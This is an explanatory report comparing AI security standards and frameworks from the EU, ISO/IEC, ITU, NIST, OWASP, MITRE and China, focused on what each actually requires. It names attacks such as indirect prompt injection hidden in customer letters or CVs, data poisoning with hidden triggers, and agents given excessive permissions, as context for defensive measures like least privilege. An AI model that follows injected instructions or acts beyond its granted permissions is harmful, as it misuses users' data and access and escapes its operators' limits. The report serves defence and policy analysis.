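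CEN and CENELEC also promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure works well enough. Clause 11 ends with a section called "Acceptance criteria", but the whole clause is only three pages long, and this section shares a page with several others. That is too little space for pass marks covering each attack on each kind of high-risk system. More likely, the section sets out how providers should choose and justify their own criteria, which would help an assessor to see what a company had promised but not to compare two companies.

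One of the draft's principles also lets providers use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify the alternatives in the technical documentation. There is a good argument for this. Defences are developing quickly, some work only for certain types of model, and a standard that required one technique could force providers to keep using it after attackers had learned to beat it.

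However, "reasonably attainable" can also mean "affordable". The insurer might decide that searching its pricing tool for hidden triggers would cost too much, and check a sample of the training data instead. An assessor would need to judge whether that is an adequate substitute, and the evidence on poisoning suggests that it often isn't. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. How much it weakens the standard depends on what Clause 12 requires a provider to document.

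### How it compares with EN 304 223

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | European Standard | Draft |
| Systems | Any AI system meant for deployment | High-risk systems under the AI Act; usable for others |
| Main users | Developers, operators and data custodians | Providers |
| Approach | 72 general provisions | Risk analysis, then measures for each type of attack |
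| Conventional cyber security | Some, such as vulnerability disclosure | Excluded |
| Testing | Required, with few details | Separate tests for the main attacks |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |
| Price | Free | Draft from €149.80 |

ETSI's standard has a much wider scope than prEN 18282. It excludes only systems that academics build purely for research and will not deploy, so it covers the insurer's claims assistant, a shop's chatbot and a talking toy. Most of these would never have to meet prEN 18282. Companies may apply it to them voluntarily, but they would gain no legal benefit.

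EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity because the European Commission did not request it, and sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC. Even a requested standard gives no presumption until it is cited in the Official Journal, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

The content of EN 304 223 would also be an obstacle, because many of its provisions concern the organisation, while the Commission's checklist calls for requirements on the product. prEN 18282 puts its recommended controls for the organisation in a non-binding annex. The provider of a high-risk system can still use EN 304 223 as part of its case for compliance, but must explain to the authorities how the measures satisfy Article 15.

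### Missed dates and a postponed law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests AI standards |
| November 2024 | Current project on prEN 18282 begins |
| 27 August 2025 | Draft due for enquiry |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree to speed up the AI standards |
| 7 May 2026 | Draft goes to enquiry |
| Mid-July 2026 | Public comment closes in Germany and Lithuania |
| 8 July 2026 | EU amends the AI Act |
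| Last quarter of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC's target for finished standards |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months late, according to the dates in CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026). The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had already agreed on two shortcuts in October 2025: a small drafting group for six delayed drafts, which CEN-CENELEC did not name, and the option to skip the formal vote.

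Skipping the vote saves a few months at most, and it could leave known errors in the standard. National bodies may approve prEN 18282 while pointing out errors in it, and CEN-CENELEC would then leave those comments for the next version. JTC 21 is to start on that version immediately after publication, but providers would meanwhile be working from the uncorrected text. The Commission's assessment then becomes the main chance to catch a serious error.

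The public could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026 in Lithuania, and until 15 July in Germany. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result. If national bodies rejected the draft, or if JTC 21 decides to make technical changes and hold a vote after all, the standard will miss its late 2026 target.

The delay also helped to change the law. Duties for the listed high-risk uses were to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. In the regulation's opening recitals, the lawmakers say compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late and because member states were late in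 setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

The amendment may also reduce the number of systems that have to meet Article 15. An AI system in a product will now count as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that only makes a lift run more efficiently will not count. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for products already covered by safety laws that give equivalent protection.

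The remaining steps could take about a year, judging by prEN 18286, an AI standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC expected the enquiry on that standard to open within weeks of the October 2025 meeting. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard was the first harmonised one for high-risk AI. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be ready around May 2027, about seven months before the first duties begin. This estimate rests on only one comparison, and security tests may be harder to agree on than management processes.

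If the European Commission finds the finished standard inadequate, it can write "common specifications" as a substitute for a harmonised standard. These also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write any, but it said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delays.

### Who wrote it, and who may know

Outsiders cannot easily find out why the draft gives generative AI so little space, because JTC 21 does not publish its working groups' agendas and minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked the Commission for the minutes of a different JTC 21 working group and for the affiliations of the committee's experts. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

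The complaint became case 1974/2025/MIK, and the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* put it to the Commission's president. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name the clients they represent.

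The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest requires the disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, but says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this view, anyone should be able to read the security standard for free once it has legal effect, but while it can still be changed, the public can read it only by buying the enquiry draft.

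The Commission also disputed the claim that large companies dominate JTC 21. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Kilian and colleagues had reported the opposite from their interviews. Both could be right if some of the independents are consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders can't check this, because the platform JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert.

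In April 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions remained, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

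The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records her view that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more transparent, and made several suggestions. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

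The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they come too late to open up most of the work on prEN 18282. They could affect the next version, especially if JTC 21 defers comments from the enquiry until then.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Some AI products will also have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Among other duties, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, the same month as the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses.

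If a company sells software for ranking job applicants that customers install on their own computers, both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act apply. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare the company from proving the same thing twice. The software counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements if the product and the company's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the company's declaration of conformity shows that the software reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply.

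The condition about Article 15 prevents the overlap from becoming a loophole. Software can be free of known vulnerabilities and still follow an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV, so a recital in the AI Act says that the risk assessment should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning. The company could use prEN 18282 to show that it has dealt with these weaknesses, and Cyber Resilience Act standards to cover the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out.

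Those standards are also late. The first came out about a year before most of the duties begin, on 18 November 2026 according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The insurer's pricing tool falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the insurer built it for its own use and does not sell it. Article 15(5) of the AI Act still requires the tool to withstand ordinary break-ins, which prEN 18282 does not cover. The insurer would have to show for itself that the tool meets that part of the requirement, probably starting with its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

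## What have ISO, IEC and ITU produced?

There is no finished international baseline of security requirements for AI systems yet. ISO and IEC have published an International Standard on attacks against AI systems, but it explains the attacks without requiring anyone to defend against them. Their certifiable standards set requirements for organisations, not for models. The ITU has a draft of general security requirements for AI systems, which it could approve in January 2027.

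### The attacks in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including public bodies and charities. According to ISS, its scope is to "provide information" about the consequences of security threats specific to AI and to describe how to detect and mitigate them.

The core of the standard is a catalogue of attacks. *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by ISO27001security, lists poisoning of data and models, evasion, model theft, membership inference, model inversion, prompt injection and output injection. For each, the standard describes how the attack works, how it could affect the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it.

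An insurer worried about hidden instructions in customers' letters could therefore look up prompt injection and find a page of advice. This is more direct help than EN 304 223 gives, since its provisions never name the attack. But the standard that offers this advice sets no requirements, so the insurer could only ask its supplier which of the attacks it had considered and what it had done about each.

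Another clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another. Mitigations can conflict. For example, if the insurer strips names from its training letters to prevent leaks, it may find it harder to trace a poisoned letter to its source.

The annexes match attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. The table of assets could help with the threat analysis that EN 304 223 requires. The insurer could use it to see which attacks threaten the letters in its training data.

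ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on detection. A control can still work against an attack nobody notices. The insurer's payment software, for example, rejects unknown bank accounts whether or not anyone has spotted the hidden instruction.

It also criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. A standard about attacks can reasonably leave out accidents, but leaving out insiders is harder to defend. The advice on poisoning should still help an insurer whose own contractor tampers with the training letters, because the damage to the model is the same as if an outsider had done it. But preventing the tampering requires different measures, because the contractor already has access.

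ISO27001security also points out that ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats that concern a system's owner, not its users or third parties. A company that uses the standard to prepare for the EU AI Act would therefore have to analyse harm to customers as well.

### How "guidance" left the title

The title and scope changed between the enquiry draft and publication.

| Version | Title, after "Cybersecurity – Artificial intelligence" | Scope |
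|---|---|---|
| Enquiry draft, 2025 | Guidance for addressing security threats to AI systems | Provides guidance on "security threats and failures" |
| Final draft, March 2026 | Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems | Addresses "security threats and compromises specific to" AI |
| Final draft, June 2026 edition | Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems | Not in the catalogue entry |
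| Published standard, October 2026 | Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems | Same as in March |

The wording of the enquiry draft comes from ISO/IEC (2025), an entry in a webshop run by ANSI, the US national body. In March 2026, ISS still listed the final draft with "Guidance" in its title, although the word no longer appeared in the scope. By June, the English title in DIN's catalogue no longer included the word either, but the German title still began with "Leitfaden", meaning guide.

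The committee is very unlikely to have added requirements late in the process, even though the word "guidance" was dropped. The published scope refers only to information and descriptions, and ISO still begins its own summary of the standard by saying that it "provides guidance".

The other changes matter more to users. Replacing "failures" with "compromises" narrows the standard to attacks on the system, so a model that leaks data because of an ordinary bug is no longer clearly covered. Adding "specific to" further separates the standard from conventional cyber security.

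### The privacy standard

A companion, ISO/IEC 27091, is meant to help organisations identify privacy risks throughout an AI system's life, evaluate their consequences and treat them. Like ISO/IEC 27090, it is guidance. The enquiry draft is 31 pages long and costs 67 Swiss francs in ISO/IEC's catalogue.

The two standards overlap on confidentiality attacks, because someone who extracts a customer's claim from a model has breached both the model's security and the customer's privacy. But a company can also harm privacy without any attack, for example by training a model on letters that customers never expected it to reuse. National bodies approved the enquiry draft, and the final draft was registered on 13 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC (2026). ISO and IEC do not appear to have published the standard since.

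### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management system standards, so a certificate against either one concerns how a company is run, though a customer may take it as a sign that the company's AI is secure.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. An organisation must compare its own measures with this list, but it may leave out any control it does not need to address its risks. It also chooses which part of the business to certify, so the insurer could certify its head office systems and leave out the team that runs the claims assistant.

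ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, according to Slovenia's national standards body, SIST (2025). A certificate shows that the organisation has policies, responsibilities and processes for AI, including a way to assess risks. Security is only one of those risks, and others include unfair decisions.

Suppose the supplier of the insurer's model holds both certificates. The supplier may have assessed prompt injection, judged the risk acceptable and recorded its reasons, and an auditor could accept that. If the supplier decided to test the model instead, the auditor would check that the tests took place and that somebody acted on the results, but would not test the model directly by sending it a letter with a hidden instruction. The supplier could also replace the model a month later and keep the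 same certificates.

Certificates are still useful to a buyer, because a supplier with no process for handling incidents will probably handle one badly. But two suppliers with identical certificates can sell models that differ greatly in how easily they follow an attacker's instructions. Revising either standard would not fix this, because ISO/IEC bans test methods and performance levels for products from management system standards.

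### The ITU's security group

The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, assigns security to Study Group 17. The group divides its work into "Questions", which are ongoing areas of work, each with its own experts. Until recently, it spread AI security across several Questions. In December 2025 it drafted a new one dedicated to AI security, Question 16, which member states had approved by April 2026.

Question 16 covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for cyber security, the misuse of AI by attackers, and security in fields that use AI, such as health care (ITU, 2026). Its tasks include developing common terminology, a roadmap of AI security standards, and tools for testing and certification. Its scope is limited to telecommunications and information technology, but few AI systems fall outside those areas.

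Study Group 17 has approved little so far that would help someone defend an AI system. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of the December meeting lists two approved Recommendations somewhat related to AI. X.1457 covers threats and security requirements for services that recommend information to users, so at best it applies to one type of AI. X.1753 is about using machine learning to protect data, not about protecting machine learning. The group also completed two technical reports, one on a strategy for AI security standards and one on evaluating the security of AI, but technical reports can't impose requirements.

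A different part of ITU-T produced F.748.77, a Recommendation on assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. It sets out criteria and procedures for evaluating the models' performance, reliability and security, according to *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The ITU approved it in December 2025 as part of its series on multimedia services. It could help a buyer structure an evaluation, but it does not set a minimum level of security for the models.

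### A draft with requirements

The ITU document closest to a baseline is X.2211. Its entry in the ITU work programme, *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), describes it as a set of "comprehensive detailed security requirements" for the whole life of an AI system. X.2211 is meant to go further than ISO/IEC 27090, whose mitigations the ITU calls "high-level", and it takes its model of an AI system from ISO/IEC 27091.

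The draft divides a system's life into six stages: planning, data preparation, model design, training, deployment, and operation with maintenance. It has no separate stage for taking a system out of use, whereas EN 304 223 covers that step with two requirements on disposal.

The project's entry lists only Korean supporters: the government, the internet security agency KISA, the research institute ETRI and Soonchunhyang University.

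The ITU registered the project on 20 September 2023, eight months before DSIT complained of a "limited focus" on baseline requirements. DSIT's description still fits, since there was only one unfinished draft. But that draft was a general set of requirements, and if the ITU had finished it by May 2024, the developer of an ordinary chatbot might have had a baseline to meet.

Korea sponsored this project before the UK sponsored a baseline, so the lack of a sponsor doesn't seem to fully explain why baselines were slow to arrive. The Korean draft took almost three years to reach governments for approval, perhaps partly because it depended on two ISO/IEC standards that were themselves unfinished. DSIT's code, by contrast, was already a finished text when it reached ETSI. A sponsor seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for a quick result.

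On 10 June 2026 Study Group 17 "determined" X.2211, meaning it judged the text ready for governments to consider. X.2211 is on the slower of ITU's approval procedures, which includes a formal consultation of member states. The faster one is for Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications. In an earlier consultation on other drafts, ITU required at least 70% of the governments that replied to agree before a study group could consider approval. As of 26 November, ITU's *Circulars*, a list of official notices, included the consultation on X.2211 but no notice of approval.

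The group's next full meeting runs from 20 to 29 January 2027, and approval there is likely. At the previous two meetings, 20 of the 21 Recommendations that came up for a final decision under this procedure passed. The exception was a guide to digital watermarking, which can help to identify AI-generated content and so is also related, at least loosely, to AI security.

ITU approval would not show whether X.2211 is a good baseline. Only registered users from the ITU's membership can read the draft (ITU, 2026), so a small developer outside the ITU cannot check how many of the "requirements" are firm or how precise they are. Once the ITU publishes X.2211, anyone will probably be able to download it for free.

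### Many drafts for one chatbot

Three other drafts went to governments in the same consultation. X.2212 contains security requirements for federated learning, and X.2213 has guidelines for services that use generative AI. X.2214 describes how AI can check whether an app's use of data matches its privacy policy, so it is more about using AI than protecting it.

Many more are on the way. In June 2026 Study Group 17 accepted 71 of 78 proposals for new work, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026). Question 16 took on 18 of them, and seven have AI agents in their titles, including one on technical requirements for autonomous agents. These proposals address agents more directly than EN 304 223 or the draft prEN 18282 do, though so far they are mostly titles and plans.

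The number of drafts is a problem. The insurer's claims assistant could come under X.2211 as an AI system and under X.2213 as a generative AI service. Planned texts on customer service systems, on interfaces to AI services and on models that look up documents before answering might also apply. A baseline is supposed to spare a buyer from working out which texts apply. The collection could work if X.2211 becomes the common minimum and the others add to it only where necessary, but if each group of drafters writes its own list, the insurer will have to compare them all.

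### Governments as members

The ITU's members are states, but they contribute unevenly to its security work. In June 2026 Study Group 17 had 410 participants from 54 countries. Of the 221 written contributions, Korea supplied about 78, China about 73, the UK 18.5 and the United States one, with joint contributions split between countries. These figures cover all the group's work, including mobile networks and digital identity as well as AI.

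The imbalance does not necessarily mean that the other countries object. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, who chairs the group, recalled in TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?* that the US, Canada and the UK had helped China to establish its AI projects because the proposals were good. He has a reason to present the group as harmonious, but its decisions would be hard to explain if the large Western countries opposed most of this work.

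Smaller economies can also start projects. Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia support a planned report on managing AI security, due in January 2027 according to ITU's *AI security management framework*. A government with few specialists may find it easier to use a free text that other governments have approved in its regulations or purchasing rules than a priced ISO/IEC standard.

However, no country has to adopt an ITU Recommendation, unlike a European Standard. Companies may also pay less attention to a text that few of the leading AI developers helped write. Some large technology firms have begun to take part, including Amazon, which joined ITU-T in 2025. Their participation may help later documents more than X.2211, which was nearly finished by then.

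### Is an international baseline coming?

ISO and IEC do not appear to be planning a version of ISO/IEC 27090 with requirements, so the ITU is more likely to produce an international baseline. X.2211 has the right scope, but developers will be able to judge it only by checking the published text for firm provisions.

| Document | Type | Date or status | Scope | Requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
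| ISO/IEC 27001 | International Standard | Current edition 2022 | Managing information security | Yes, for organisations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard | 2023 | Managing AI | Yes, for organisations |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | International Standard | October 2026 | Attacks specific to AI | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Draft International Standard | Final draft, July 2026 | Privacy risks in AI | No, guidance |
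| ITU-T X.1457 | Recommendation | December 2025 | Services that recommend information | Yes, according to its title, for one type of service |
| ITU-T F.748.77 | Recommendation | December 2025 | Assessing foundation models | Assessment criteria, not a security minimum |
| ITU-T X.2211 | Draft Recommendation | With governments since June 2026 | AI systems in general | Planned |
| ITU-T X.2213 | Draft Recommendation | With governments since June 2026 | Generative AI services | No, guidelines |

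## What do national agencies and industry groups provide instead?

National agencies and industry groups publish free lists of attacks, catalogues of security measures and advice on choosing between them. Many of these documents change faster than formal standards and go into more detail, but most leave users to decide which measures to adopt, so they are not baselines. China is an exception, because it had published requirements for generative AI services before DSIT made its complaint.

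### What NIST offers

NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines attacks on AI systems and groups them by stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The current edition, published in March 2025, has an index that gives each attack a code, so that other documents can refer to a specific attack. Vassilev said in a presentation that the index would also help companies build products that check compliance.

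On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on AI agents and includes a separate index of them. Comments close on 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a 29 September executive order required US agencies to switch terms. The subject is the same, but anyone looking for NIST's work on AI security now has to search for both terms.

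The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Only part of it is about securing AI systems; the rest covers using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

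The control overlays, which adapt NIST's general security controls to AI, are more specific. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents, and hopes to finish all five in 2027 if it has the resources. The January 2026 outline is only a sample. It works through 11 controls and lists 48 other candidates, from filtering a model's output to automatic voltage controls.

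### One NIST control

Every entry in the outline has the same structure. The table summarises the one for control AC-06, least privilege.

| Part of the entry | AC-06 |
|---|---|
| Requirement, unchanged from the general catalogue | Allow users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks |
| In the standard set for moderate impact? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI system's life | All |
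| Assumption | The organisation's general access system may also manage access to the AI system |
| Added guidance | Work out the minimum access for users, services, models and data pipelines. Include AI agents and other machine accounts. Consider separate identities for training, running and monitoring the model. Restrict service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. Expect permissions to change over time |
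| Attacks addressed | Two codes from the taxonomy, for poisoning models and poisoning data |

The insurer could apply this to its health insurance pricing tool. The program that trains the tool would use an account that can read the training records but not the live customer database. The program that calculates premiums could read the finished model but not alter it, so an attacker who took over that program could not use its account to poison the model.

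An organisation selecting controls starts with NIST's moderate-impact set already in place. It picks the overlay for each type of AI it uses, looks up the controls for each stage of the system's life and adapts them to its circumstances. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them, so if a supplier says that it "uses the NIST overlays", a buyer still has to ask which controls the supplier chose.

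### OWASP's lists and the AI Exchange

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. It also has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in September 2026, after testing its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, came third. According to Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, the experts' judgement matches the incident data most clearly on this risk.

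The list is meant to raise awareness, and OWASP deliberately leaves it incomplete. For audits, OWASP has a separate checklist called AISVS, which sets out technical requirements with three levels of verification. Its structure is closer to a baseline than that of anything else OWASP publishes on AI. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which comes from outside the standards bodies and concerns enforcing rules on agents while they run.

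The AI Exchange is OWASP's reference work on all of AI security, with more than 300 pages and over 50 controls, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. It covers every kind of AI and has separate parts on general controls, attacks through a model's inputs, attacks during development, attacks on the running system, testing and privacy.

A user starts by answering questions about the system, for example whether the model can trigger actions and whether outsiders can get text into its input. The answers identify the relevant threats, and a table lists the controls for each one. The user then separates the controls it must implement from those it must ask a supplier for, and records its reasons and evidence. OWASP warns that many controls are expensive and can make a model less accurate, so adopting all of them would be a mistake.

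For the insurer's claims assistant, these questions lead quickly to indirect prompt injection. One of the main controls against it is "least model privilege", OWASP's version of AC-06. For agents, it includes these measures:

- The agent can use a tool only if somebody has explicitly allowed it.
- Permissions are tied to a particular task.
- Each agent has its own identity.
- An agent that delegates work cannot pass on wider permissions than it holds.
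- Systems outside the model enforce the limits.

Tying permissions to the task would close the gap that EN 304 223 leaves in the assistant's access to policies. The NIST entry also covers agents, but it was written for predictive AI and does not go this far. The free industry document has the more useful instruction for the insurer, but neither the insurer nor its supplier is obliged to follow it.

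### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. It groups them by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how), and includes mitigations and case studies. The September 2025 edition contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The latest data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), is version 2026.07.

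Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. Higher grades are for realistic demonstrations and real attacks. The grades help the insurer decide what to defend against first, and they address a common complaint that many attacks on AI exist only in academic papers.

MITRE can add new kinds of system quickly. In February 2026 it analysed OpenClaw, a new agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified the techniques attackers most depend on (MITRE, 2026). Its researchers have also written scripts for staging attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot, so that defenders can practise. MITRE planned to release the code publicly (MITRE, 2026). None of this requires developers to do anything, but testers could use it to decide what to try.

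### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024, two months after DSIT's call for views. The coalition publishes papers and open-source tools on subjects such as AI supply chains, risk governance and the secure design of agents. Its members have inside knowledge of the systems, but they would have to pay to meet any strict requirement they wrote.

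OASIS Open, the consortium that hosts CoSAI, writes standards, so CoSAI has a ready way to turn its advice into a formal specification. On its own, CoSAI's guidance is voluntary and does not set minimum security requirements for AI products.

### China's requirements

China's national committee for cyber security standards, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* in February 2024. Three months later, DSIT did not include TC260 in its list of standards bodies. TC260 issued the requirements as a technical document, which is less formal than a national standard. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Two companion standards cover the security of training data and data labelling.

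The 2024 document sets numerical pass marks, which EN 304 223 does not. For example, testers must ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. However, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and most of these tests are about content, such as banned political material, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass them and still follow an instruction hidden in a customer's letter.

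The check on training data has a similar limit. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% of them must be acceptable. This would reveal a dataset full of banned material. But if an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents among ten million, the reviewers would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing one.

China's experience supports the view that standards bodies needed someone with authority to ask for a baseline. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and TC260 finished its requirements about six months later. Providers must assess their services against such requirements before registering them with the authorities, so TC260's requirements had a practical effect from the start.

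### Speed, openness and legal force

| Document | Revision | Who decides | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Typically every five years | National bodies | Usually paid |
| NIST taxonomy | Edition in 2025, new draft in 2026 | NIST, after public comment | Free |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Continuous | Project leaders; anyone can propose changes | Free, without copyright |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025 | MITRE | Free |
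| CoSAI papers | As needed | Member companies and contributors | Free |
| Chinese national standard | As needed | Government standards authorities | Free to read |

A list of attacks benefits from frequent revision. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. A catalogue that a committee revises every five years will miss many attacks. Broad requirements, such as limiting permissions, go out of date more slowly.

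Agencies can also be slower than standards bodies. NIST published its concept for the overlays in August 2025 and still had no full draft 14 months later. ETSI took less time than that to turn the UK's code into a European Standard.

Being able to comment also doesn't give people control over the result. NIST consults widely, but a president can change its vocabulary with one order, and nobody could do that to an ISO standard. OWASP accepts suggestions from anyone, and its contribution rules ban advertising. But some of the companies that sponsor its generative AI project sell AI security products, and no country or consumer group has a vote.

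A contract can cite any of these documents, but a promise to follow "the OWASP AI Exchange" is weak because the text could change the next day. The contract should name a dated copy and the specific controls required, since the Exchange is a list of controls to choose from. A promise to "address the OWASP Top 10" is weaker still, because a supplier could say that one filter addresses prompt injection.

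Legislators can refer to these documents too, but the effect depends on the legal system. US federal agencies already have to use NIST's general controls, so the government could make an overlay binding on them without involving a standards body. Under the EU AI Act, a company can use OWASP or NIST material as evidence of good security, but doing so does not give the company a presumption of conformity.

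### The same people, the same text

The clearest link between industry groups and standards bodies is Rob van der Veer, a Dutch consultant who founded OWASP's AI Exchange in 2022. He also worked on ISO/IEC 27090 and became co-editor in the JTC 21 working group that wrote prEN 18282. At first he brought OWASP's material to the group as a representative of the Netherlands.

In January 2024 OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation of CEN and CENELEC. National bodies approved the application in a six-week vote, according to *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (van der Veer, 2024). For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could read documents, attend meetings and contribute text. Van der Veer told OWASP's board that some people in CEN and CENELEC had not always taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body. Liaison status would help with that, and OWASP's contribution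 would no longer depend on one person.

OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". OWASP gives up all copyright in the Exchange, so a committee can use the text without permission or credit. As a result, readers may pay for an ISO/IEC or European draft containing wording that OWASP offers for free.

It is unclear how much of OWASP's text survived. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. prEN 18282 is about 55 pages long, so the committee must have cut or condensed a good deal. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) reported in February 2025 that the working group had approved the EU text and sent it for consultation. Commission officials criticised the AI Act drafts the same month.

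OWASP also allowed more people to influence the European standard. Its list of contributors names 17 people who reviewed the standard in summer 2026, including nine based in the United States and an employee of OpenAI. This gave the committee expertise it needed, but it also let people outside Europe influence the standard without going through a European national body.

Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, OWASP urged governments to adopt practical security standards from open organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. Speaking for OWASP was John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead there who works at Kainos. He later wrote the guide to implementing the UK code, which became the basis for ETSI's own guide. Government agencies also share people. MITRE employees helped NIST write the Cyber AI Profile, and a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute co-wrote the taxonomy.

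This exchange saves each committee from starting from scratch, but it also makes agreement between the documents less significant than it looks. OWASP describes the Exchange as "the consensus on AI security" and as fully aligned with ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, but the Exchange's founder helped write both. If all three recommend the same measure, they may all reflect one group's opinion.

### Substitute or raw material?

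The frameworks may have made formal baselines less urgent. By May 2024 a company could already use ATLAS, the AI Exchange, an OWASP Top 10, NIST's taxonomy and the guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. This fits the view of the techUK members who saw no need for a new national code. Specialists who had good free material may also have seen little reason to spend years on a standards committee.

There is little direct evidence that existing guidance delayed a baseline. Nobody appears to have rejected a proposed one because OWASP or NIST had already covered the subject. The frameworks had not met the need either, since many businesses in DSIT's survey used AI without any AI-specific security practices. Free advice mainly helps firms that know to look for it, whereas a baseline can reach the others through their contracts and suppliers.

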